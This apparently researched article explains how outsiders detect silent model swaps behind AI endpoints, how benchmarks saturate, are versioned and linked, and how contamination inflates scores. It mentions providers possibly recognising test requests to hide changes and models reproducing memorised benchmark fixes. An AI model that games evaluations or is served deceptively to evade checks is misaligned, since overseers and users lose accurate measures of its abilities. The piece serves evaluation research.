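Suppose there are only two candidate tokens. Between Monday and Tuesday, the first token's average log probability falls from −0.5 to −0.9, and the second's rises from −1.2 to −0.8. Each average has moved by 0.4, so S is 0.4. Whether that is a large change depends on how much the endpoint normally varies, which is why step 5 is necessary.

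The team used this method to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They replaced the shuffling with a stricter rule, which required S to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, from 7 of the 10 providers. All but three involved models with openly available weights, where users might expect more stability because anyone can download the original files. Fireworks had nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints. OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints, although it would have had about six at the average rate for all providers in the time the team monitored them.

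Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers about the earlier cases. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So nobody outside these companies can say how many of the 37 alarms were correct or how many real changes the strict rule missed. At least one alarm was probably trivial, because the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text of the tokens had changed.

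The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing OpenRouter requests to its GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 output tokens, which makes the test more expensive. A provider that wanted to hide changes could also try to recognise the test requests and answer them with an old copy of the model.

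The method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues doesn't need log probabilities. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most probable token. If one token is far more probable than the rest, a small change to the model makes no visible difference. But if two tokens are almost tied, random noise on the servers makes the answer alternate between them, and even a tiny change to the weights can make the model choose the same one every time. The team calls prompts that produce such ties "border inputs".

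Prompts that get more than one answer when repeated are easy to find on most endpoints. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps the ones whose answers vary. The tester then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later takes three new samples of each to check whether the mixture of answers is still there. Using five prompts reduces false alarms. Three samples from a prompt split evenly between two answers will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, but this will happen on all five prompts only about one time in a thousand (0.25⁵), if the samples are independent.

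In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes, including the Together AI redirect. They had direct confirmation only for the redirect, though another notice from Together AI may help explain two of the other seven changes. In a separate search of 131 inexpensive endpoints, they found border inputs on 78%.

Both papers also tested their methods on models the researchers had altered by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. The table gives AUC, the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The 2025 test used five models, while the 2026 test used nine and a wider range of alterations, so AUCs from different years aren't strictly comparable. Costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

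| Method | What the tester needs | Cost per year | AUC | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 | 2025 |
| 100 algebra questions | Output text | $332 | 0.878 | 2025 |
| Comparing longer replies to 25 prompts | Output text | $146 | 0.670 | 2025 |
| Comparing replies at temperature zero | Output text | $67 | 0.88 | 2026 |
| Border inputs | Output text | $2.20 | 0.90 | 2026 |

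The main advantage of the newer methods is that they cost less. In the 2025 test, log-probability tracking cost less than a thousandth as much as the algebra questions. It was only slightly more accurate, and the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap.

Another approach is to compare the style of large samples of a model's writing. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) asked models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as word count, emotional tone and how predictable each text was to an older model. It then compared pairs of samples with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the researchers split each of five models' texts into two sets of 11,000, the test correctly found no difference between the sets. It also distinguished different models. When the researchers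 compared mixtures of text from two models, the test detected a difference of four or five percentage points in the proportions, but not a difference of one point. It would therefore have had little chance of detecting Anthropic's routing fault in early August 2025, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers.

Five comparisons are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, which matters for continuous monitoring. A test at the usual 5% level, run once a day, would give about 18 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, statistics that let a tester add up evidence day by day and stop at any point without raising the chance of a false alarm. Its method sends the same prompts to every endpoint, whereas border inputs differ between models and the tester may have to find new ones after each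 change.

An alarm doesn't show which model is now behind the endpoint, but other tools try to identify it. One, LLMmap, can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight questions, but it can only choose among models already in its reference set. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* also cites a comparison by Cai and colleagues, who concluded that methods based on software alone are unreliable when the substitution is subtle.

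### Different or worse?

None of these detectors shows whether a model has become better or worse. S is an average of absolute differences, so it doesn't show the direction of a change, and the reply to the letter "x" doesn't measure skill in bookkeeping or chemistry. A security fix, a new graphics chip and a badly quantized copy could all trigger the same alert. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that testers treat an alert as a reason to start a more thorough investigation.

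Counting changed answers on a real benchmark doesn't show whether accuracy has really fallen, either. Kübler and colleagues compared two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B with the original. In the first version, 8.7% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. In the second, 9.0% changed, and losses outnumbered gains by about 200 out of 2,300 changed answers, so accuracy really fell, by 0.8 percentage points.

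This comparison uses McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, which ignores every question on which the two runs agree. If the model hasn't become better or worse, each remaining question is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so a large excess of losses is evidence of a decline. Some scores will always change because model output varies randomly. When the team ran the original model again with the same command, 1.3% of the scores changed. On other hardware or serving software, up to 2.8% did.

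### How many questions does it take?

Suppose a model scored 80% when it was new, and a tester wants to know whether its score has fallen to 77%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size. These two choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution.

If the tester draws different questions for each run, the chance variation of both runs counts, and the number of questions in each run has to be

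(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

If both runs use the same questions, the tester can compare them pair by pair. How hard a question is no longer matters, because it is equally hard both times. Only the questions with different outcomes add to the uncertainty. If these make up 10% of the total, the calculation becomes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 860.

With 860 questions, a true fall of three points would appear as about 56 losses and 30 gains. A tester looking only for a decline can use a one-sided test, as Kübler and colleagues do, and needs about 680 questions.

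Pairing reduces the sample this much only if 10% of the outcomes differ, which the tester can't know in advance. If 20% differ, the required sample doubles to about 1,700 questions. Randomness alone can cause that much difference. Kübler and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.3 for one experiment because it made about 20% of the answers switch between right and wrong in each run. Pairing also requires the first run's result for each question, so a tester who kept only the total score has to use the larger, unpaired sample.

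Many well-known benchmarks are too small to reliably detect small declines in a model's score. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 questions. If a model initially scores 80% and its outcomes later differ on 10% of the questions, a paired comparison could reliably detect a fall of about six points or more. With two independent runs of that size, the fall would have to be about 12 points or more.

Some questions are more useful than others for detecting changes, however. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, and the outcome never varied on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out almost halved the work, and the remaining questions still captured 1,662 of the 1,864 changes that one of the quantized versions had caused.

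### Watching one model every day

Some outsiders now test the same models repeatedly to see whether providers have "nerfed" them (gaming slang for weakened). Nerf Bench does this with private tasks and a band from 90% to 110% of a model's reference score. For a model with a reference score of 80%, the band runs from 72% to 88%, so a fall to 77% stays well inside it. A wide band is sensible when each run is small. On a run of 100 tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of four points, so an unchanged model would still score below 72% a few times in every hundred runs. Such a monitor can catch a serious failure, but a result inside the band doesn't show that the model is unchanged.

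*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, an open project that publishes its logs. The project began on 24 September 2026, about two and a half days after the release of Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't detect earlier changes. NinjaHawk first tried 2,336 questions four times each. The model was either always right or always wrong on about 97% of them, and removing those left 78 for the daily test.

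Accuracy on these 78 questions was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither change met the threshold that NinjaHawk had set in advance. The smallest fall that the project could reliably detect over ten days was 6.6 points, or about five questions. These are the questions on which the model's results are most likely to change. If its results on all the others stayed the same, a fall of that size would lower its accuracy on the full 2,336 by only 0.2 points. The test would not detect a fault that mainly affected questions the model had always got right.

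NinjaHawk also made deliberate changes to check whether LiveNerf could detect them. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to medium lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, with an uncertainty of 3.9, so the drop was hardly distinguishable from chance. But the model wrote 26% fewer tokens at medium effort and 62% fewer at low effort. Answer length may therefore reveal a cut in effort, like the one in Claude Code in March 2026, sooner than accuracy does. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, with an uncertainty of 6.3, so accuracy alone didn't reveal the change of model in that trial. NinjaHawk acknowledges that LiveNerf therefore can't rule out such a swap.

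NinjaHawk reviewed 80 of the questions and found eight answers in the key that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. This is partly because the questions were selected for varying answers, which a model is likely to give when a question has no clear answer. Errors in the key matter less for tracking one model over time than for comparing models, because the same errors apply every day. Anyone can check LiveNerf's questions for such errors because they come from public benchmarks, but a provider could also recognise the questions and treat them differently. Nerf Bench's tasks are private, which makes them harder for a provider to recognise but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them.

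A change in the tester's own hardware can also look like a decline in the model. The effect Anthropic found on Terminal-Bench was smaller on 227 SWE-bench problems, where up to five times the normal memory raised the score by 1.5 points. Even so, a tester who moved to a computer with less memory could report a similar drop in a model that hadn't changed.

LiveNerf reduces this risk by using one fixed version of Claude Code with fixed prompts and settings. This measures the model more cleanly but reveals little about the product most people use. LiveNerf would probably have missed the lower default effort in March 2026 because its settings don't follow the defaults. A monitor that always used the newest version with its default settings could have detected that change, but it couldn't have shown whether the model or the software around it was responsible.

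## How can scores be compared when the test itself changes?

Benchmark designers have to revise their tests when leading models get close to the maximum score, some questions turn out to be faulty, or some answers go out of date. Old and new scores then appear under the same name but come from different tests, even if the model hasn't changed.

### When a test no longer separates the best models

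*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that models seem able to reach. If the top scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated. The definition leaves out human performance because models can surpass it and still differ measurably from one another.

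The team measures saturation with the highest score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅. SE is the standard error of the gap between them, or roughly how much the gap would vary by chance:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The team estimates SE at 3.4 percentage points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

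Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks and studied 14 properties that might affect it, such as a benchmark's age, size, languages and answer format. They found high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 of them. The share was 43% for benchmarks released in the previous two years and 55% for benchmarks more than five years old, but the trend with age wasn't statistically significant.

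The figure of "nearly half" depends heavily on how the team calculates SE. The team replaces the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, so MATH-500 counts as a test of about 22 questions. If all 500 questions counted, SE would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which the team would class as low. When the team tried the ordinary calculation on all 60 benchmarks, more than four fifths changed category, although the ranking changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are saturated.

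The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it measures only how close the scores are to each other. LiveBench, whose questions change regularly, has an index of 0.99 even though the best models score only about 79% on it.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, still separated the best models after years of use. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. A private test can still become too easy as models improve, even if its questions never leak. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with open answers. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions.

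If a valid test is saturated, meaning every leading model gets almost everything right, the models have probably mastered the task. Anyone who still wants to compare them needs a harder test.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. FrontierMath Tier 4 took 14 months to saturate. Epoch AI launched it on 11 July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, written mostly by mathematics professors and postdocs. The best model at the time scored about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

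*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026. Astra also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

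The two scores come from different versions of the test. OpenAI, which supports the project, had found more errors than expected in FrontierMath. Epoch AI then used two AI models to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers. The corrected version followed on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43.

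All models' scores rose on FrontierMath v2, while rankings stayed broadly similar (Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). But the corrections can't explain most of the climb from 5%. At launch, the models had together solved only three Tier 4 problems. Even if one model had solved all three and deserved credit for all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, it would have scored 15 out of 43, or 35%.

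Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a harder test that Epoch AI has since added. It consists of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, and a model must produce a proof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra, which scores 98% on another FrontierMath test, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

### Faulty and outdated questions

Stanford researchers Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong have developed a faster way to find bad questions. They look for questions that an unusually large number of models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each question, and a person decides whether it is flawed. In a trial on nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions they flagged had real flaws. That figure doesn't show how many flawed questions the method missed.

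Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, although its method flags individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. For one question with the answer "$5", the scoring software rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In another case, correcting a benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

Faulty questions matter more as models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of a test's questions, so that a model with perfect knowledge scores 95%. The faulty key accounts for at most a tenth of the points missed by a model that scores 50%, but up to half of those missed by a model that scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, had checks that rejected working solutions.

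Other questions have answers that are correct at first but become wrong later, such as questions about a sporting record or the latest version of a program. The problems in FrontierMath Erdős will also go out of date, because each is open only until somebody solves it.

### Keeping track of versions

Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives every task a version such as 3-A. The number changes when a revision could affect results, for example through new questions, prompts, scoring rules or time limits. The letter changes when users have to start the task differently, such as when an option is renamed. Scores from 3-A and 3-B are comparable, but scores from 3-A and 4-A may not be.

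Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, to show how a changed test complicates comparison. In February 2026, the task moved from version 3-A to 4-B, partly because the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. In the guide's invented figures, GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4. Because GPT-5 had more time, the 4.6-point gap may not be due to the model alone.

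To compare the models fairly, evaluators can backfill, which means running the old model on the new version of the test. In the example, GPT-4o then scores 92.0%, and the gap shrinks to 3.5 points. Evaluators can also freeze the test and run the new model on the old version, where GPT-5 scores 94.0% and the gap is 3.1 points. Each of these scores has a standard error of four to seven points, so neither comparison shows that GPT-5 is better.

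Both methods cost money. Backfilling is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model, and freezing preserves any faults in the old test. Epoch AI chose to backfill FrontierMath, but only for a selection of notable models.

Small technical changes need a record too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several, including a new default in November 2025 that let a run count even if up to 2% of its samples failed. Epoch AI gave that change its own version number, 1.1.1, although it expected the effect to be smaller than the usual statistical error.

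### Linking two versions through an anchor

If nobody can rerun every model, statistics can estimate the missing scores. The usual approach comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The parameter a is the question's discrimination, or how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

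The formula also shows why saturated tests provide little information. The information a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P), which is highest when P is 50%. A question that a model answers correctly 97% of the time gives only about a ninth as much information as one it answers correctly half the time.

Rearranging the formula gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b), where the left-hand side is the log-odds. If two versions of a test differ only in difficulty, switching versions changes every model's log-odds by the same amount. Evaluators can find that amount using an anchor, which is a model or question that both versions share.

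Suppose a model scores 60% on version 1 of a test and 40% on version 2. A newer model is tested only on version 2 and scores 70%.

1. The anchor model's log-odds are ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 on version 1 and ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41 on version 2. Version 2 is therefore harder by 0.81 (before rounding).
2. The newer model's log-odds on version 2 are ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85.
3. On version 1, they should be 0.85 + 0.81 = 1.66.
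4. Converting back gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1.66)), or about 84%.

Adding the anchor's 20-point difference to version 2 scores is simpler but can produce impossible estimates for version 1. A score of 70% would become 90%, but 85% would become 105%.

The estimate of 84% is uncertain because it combines the chance errors of three scores. Its 95% interval runs from about 79% to 88% with 500 independent questions in each version, and from about 72% to 91% with 100.

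### How the link can fail

The calculation assumes that both versions separate models equally sharply. The same three scores imply that the newer model would get 74% on version 1 if version 2 separates models twice as sharply as version 1, and 95% if it separates them half as sharply. Evaluators can't detect this difference with a single anchor model, so they need at least two, of different abilities.

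The anchor model must also stay the same. Suppose the provider altered it between the two runs, and the altered model would have scored only 56% on version 1 instead of 60%. Part of the drop in the anchor's score then comes from the alteration, and the newer model's estimate should be 82%. If the anchor had seen version 1's answers in training, its 60% on that version would be too high, and so would the estimate.

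Both versions also have to measure the same ability. If version 2 adds tasks that require a web browser, a model trained specifically for browsing may do well on it without being any better at the questions in version 1. The formula would wrongly count this as a general improvement.

Scores near 0% or 100% are poor for linking versions of a test. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer moves a score from 98% to 99%, which raises the log-odds by 0.70, almost as much as going from 40% to 60%. The basic formula also lets scores approach 0% and 100%, but lucky guesses keep multiple-choice scores above zero, and faulty answer keys keep even a perfect model below 100%. The formula also describes single questions, so applying it to a total score, as in the example, treats all the questions in a version as equally hard.

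### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula to link whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Fitting the formula estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, with models that have taken several benchmarks as anchors. A saturated benchmark can stay in the calculation because it still helps to place older models.

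The published index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model relative to those two. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where benchmarks are most informative.

The same gain in ECI points can raise scores by very different amounts on different tests. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

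Ho and colleagues found that the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Its ability estimates also fairly closely matched the time horizons measured by the research group METR, although METR has since revised the set of tasks it uses to measure them. So a single number captures much of what benchmarks have in common.

A single score also hides some differences that matter to users. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes four abilities instead of one, partly because a single scale of difficulty cannot represent tests that are trivial for people but hard for AI.

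The links between benchmarks can also be weak. Anthropic has built its own version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. An online summary titled *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because few results connect these benchmarks to the public ones. The public index has a similar problem with new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, since few models have done well on them yet. Those estimates change as more results arrive, and a model's ECI can change with them even if nobody has retested the model, so an ECI score should be reported with its date.

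Another objection, made in *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, is that most scores have no natural units, so the slope of a trend line may reflect the choice of scale more than the speed of progress. On the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two gains are almost equal in percentage points, but in log-odds the second is more than twice as large as the first, so progress appears to accelerate. The ECI applies one scale consistently, but this doesn't make its units natural.

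### An index that replaces its tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index using fixed weights and replaces tests as they become outdated. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). The next day, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, which dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and added two tests. It had delayed updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out. Three days later, version 4.3 replaced one test and upgraded another.

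On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index, removing three tests, adding two and upgrading three. None of the nine tests in version 5 had been in the index in the same form on 3 September.

GPT-6 Astra scores 57 in version 5, down from 61. The drop isn't evidence that the model became worse, because the tests are different. The ranking also changed. Astra is now second, one point behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Fable 5.1, which used to rank above it.

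The gap between the best model and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5, partly because the new tests spread scores out more. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings doubled from 10 points to 20, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's grew from 20 to 29. But increasing a 3-point gap by the same proportions would give only 4 to 6 points. The rest must come from what the new tests measure or from models released between the two versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model in the comparison, was furthest behind on two of the tests added in version 5.

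Removing easy questions also lowers scores. CritPt v2 has 70 physics questions, but the index now leaves out 30 that seven leading models had answered correctly every time. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it also answered the other 30 correctly, it would score 84% on the full set.

These changes help buyers distinguish between the models on sale today, but they make the index unsuitable for measuring progress over several years. Artificial Analysis has therefore launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks the underlying difficulty will remain because the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests of the best models.

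### Rankings or absolute scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that people should expect less from scores. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers reused public test sets in ways that statisticians warned against and still made progress. His explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, while absolute scores don't.

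The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed (Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate*). Researchers later created ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

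Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to today's language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, but each language model has seen different data. A weaker model may therefore have been better prepared for a particular test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same examples before comparing them. This would show which model learns the task best, but a customer who uses the models as sold may care more about how they perform without fine-tuning.

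Combining many tests creates a further problem, which Hardt compares to voting. Suppose model A beats model B on three tests out of five, and an index averages their ranks. A's average is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a weaker model, C, is added to the index. It comes last on the three tests that A wins but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. An index that averages scores avoids this reversal, but its ranking still depends on the choice of tests and weights.

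Recent cases fit Hardt's view fairly well. Correcting FrontierMath raised the scores but left the rankings much the same, while replacing the tests in the Intelligence Index reversed the order of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. However, DeepSeek-R1 jumped to second place when a single benchmark was corrected, so corrections can also change the order.

Rankings are also not enough for many decisions that people base on evaluations. A company choosing between two models can use a ranking, but a company deciding whether to let a model do its bookkeeping unsupervised needs to know how often the model makes mistakes. Even the best of ten models may fail on 38% of the tasks.

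## How is contamination controlled when new models keep arriving?

Contamination can also make a benchmark stale, even if its items stay the same. Whether it affects a particular model depends on when an item became public and on the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data includes little or no material.

Suppose a tester publishes 500 questions on 1 June. A model with a cutoff that March can't have learned the answers in training, but one with a cutoff that December may have. Publishing the questions doesn't make the first model's result less valid, but if the second model scores ten points higher, nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the gain comes from memory.

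Publication dates and training cutoffs are only a rough guide to contamination. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) warns that information about both may be incomplete, and that a model may have been trained on a copy of the test text from another source.

### How answers reach a model

The simplest form of contamination is an exact leak, where a question and its answer appear word for word in the training data. Developers can search for exact leaks, but outsiders rarely have access to the data. Paraphrases are harder to find, because a translated or reworded question reveals the same answer without matching the original text. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions allegations that paraphrased test items in the training data raised the scores of Meta's Llama 4. Meta denied boosting the scores.

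A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test, even to questions written after its training cutoff. Meta's ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read, is designed to prevent this. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent works in a sealed container without internet access, source code or the code's change history. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because agents at work can often search the web.

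Developers can also train a model on tasks that imitate a benchmark's format without copying any item. This isn't strictly contamination, and it may teach the model something useful, but the score overstates how well the model does the same kind of work in another format. Searching for copied text or testing the model on new, similar items wouldn't reveal the problem.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

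SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, and its scores became a standard part of model announcements. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting these scores, and it advised other developers to do the same.

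OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had access to the original fix, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much in the worst cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its solution from the task's ID alone.

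OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The examples prove only that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks, not how many points this added. Epoch AI also rates the benchmark's contamination risk as high.

Faulty tests made the contamination worse. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description. A programmer who solves such a task correctly will probably fail the test, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass. A model that solved everything except these 82 tasks would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks where memory helped most.

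OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the recommendation lasted five months. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI gave the broken tasks, not leaks, as its reason for withdrawing the recommendation. But its April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 had included a note beside the SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

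### What the controls cost

The easiest way to control contamination is to keep a held-out test set private, since nobody has to write new items. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to the company that runs it. Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test data private had no measurable effect on saturation.

Benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench try to limit contamination by using recent questions. Their maintainers have to keep writing or collecting questions and checking them, and scores from different months come from different tests. Recently dated texts can also contain old material. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify about 500 texts from each of two regularly updated sources. About 92% of the BBC articles covered recent events, but about 98% of the Wikipedia texts covered historical material that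 a model could have learned elsewhere.

Generated variants change the details of an existing item, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem, so that a memorised answer is wrong. They take little effort to produce if a program can also calculate the new answers, a requirement that limits the method to certain subjects. A model that has memorised the solution steps can still apply them to new numbers. A variant can also accidentally be harder than the original, so a lower score on variants doesn't prove contamination.

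Questions about future events have no answers to leak when they are asked. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, FreshBench, takes questions from prediction markets, such as what President Biden's approval rating would be on 7 June 2024. ForecastBench also uses questions about the future. Testers normally have to wait for the outcome before they can score the answers, and once it is in the news, later models may have trained on it. These questions also measure only forecasting, so they can't replace a test of programming or chemistry.

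FreshBench avoids waiting for outcomes by using questions whose answers are already known and treating events after a model's release as that model's future. This works only if the model can't search the web and the provider hasn't updated it under the same name. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall for events after a model's release, and that newer models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families are better overall but decline faster. The decline alone doesn't measure contamination, because remembering an event is easier than predicting one even if no test question leaked.

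The last option is to look for contamination afterwards, as OpenAI did. Researchers with access to training data can search it for test items. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who compared performance on the programming problems most and least similar to the training data. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two well-known benchmarks. Common problems may also be easier, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Without the training data, testers can hide part of an item and ask the model to fill it in. Wohnig and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 57% of cases.

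A positive result from such a test shows exposure, but a negative one may mean only that the tester used the wrong prompt. In their review of earlier work, Tan and colleagues note that exposure affects some models' scores more than others'. They add that inflated scores don't necessarily change how the models rank.

### LiveClin: a new medical exam every six months

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, describe a benchmark that replaces all of its items every January and July. It uses case reports, which are articles in which doctors describe a particular patient's illness and treatment. The first version has 6,605 questions about 1,407 cases. The team made them as follows:

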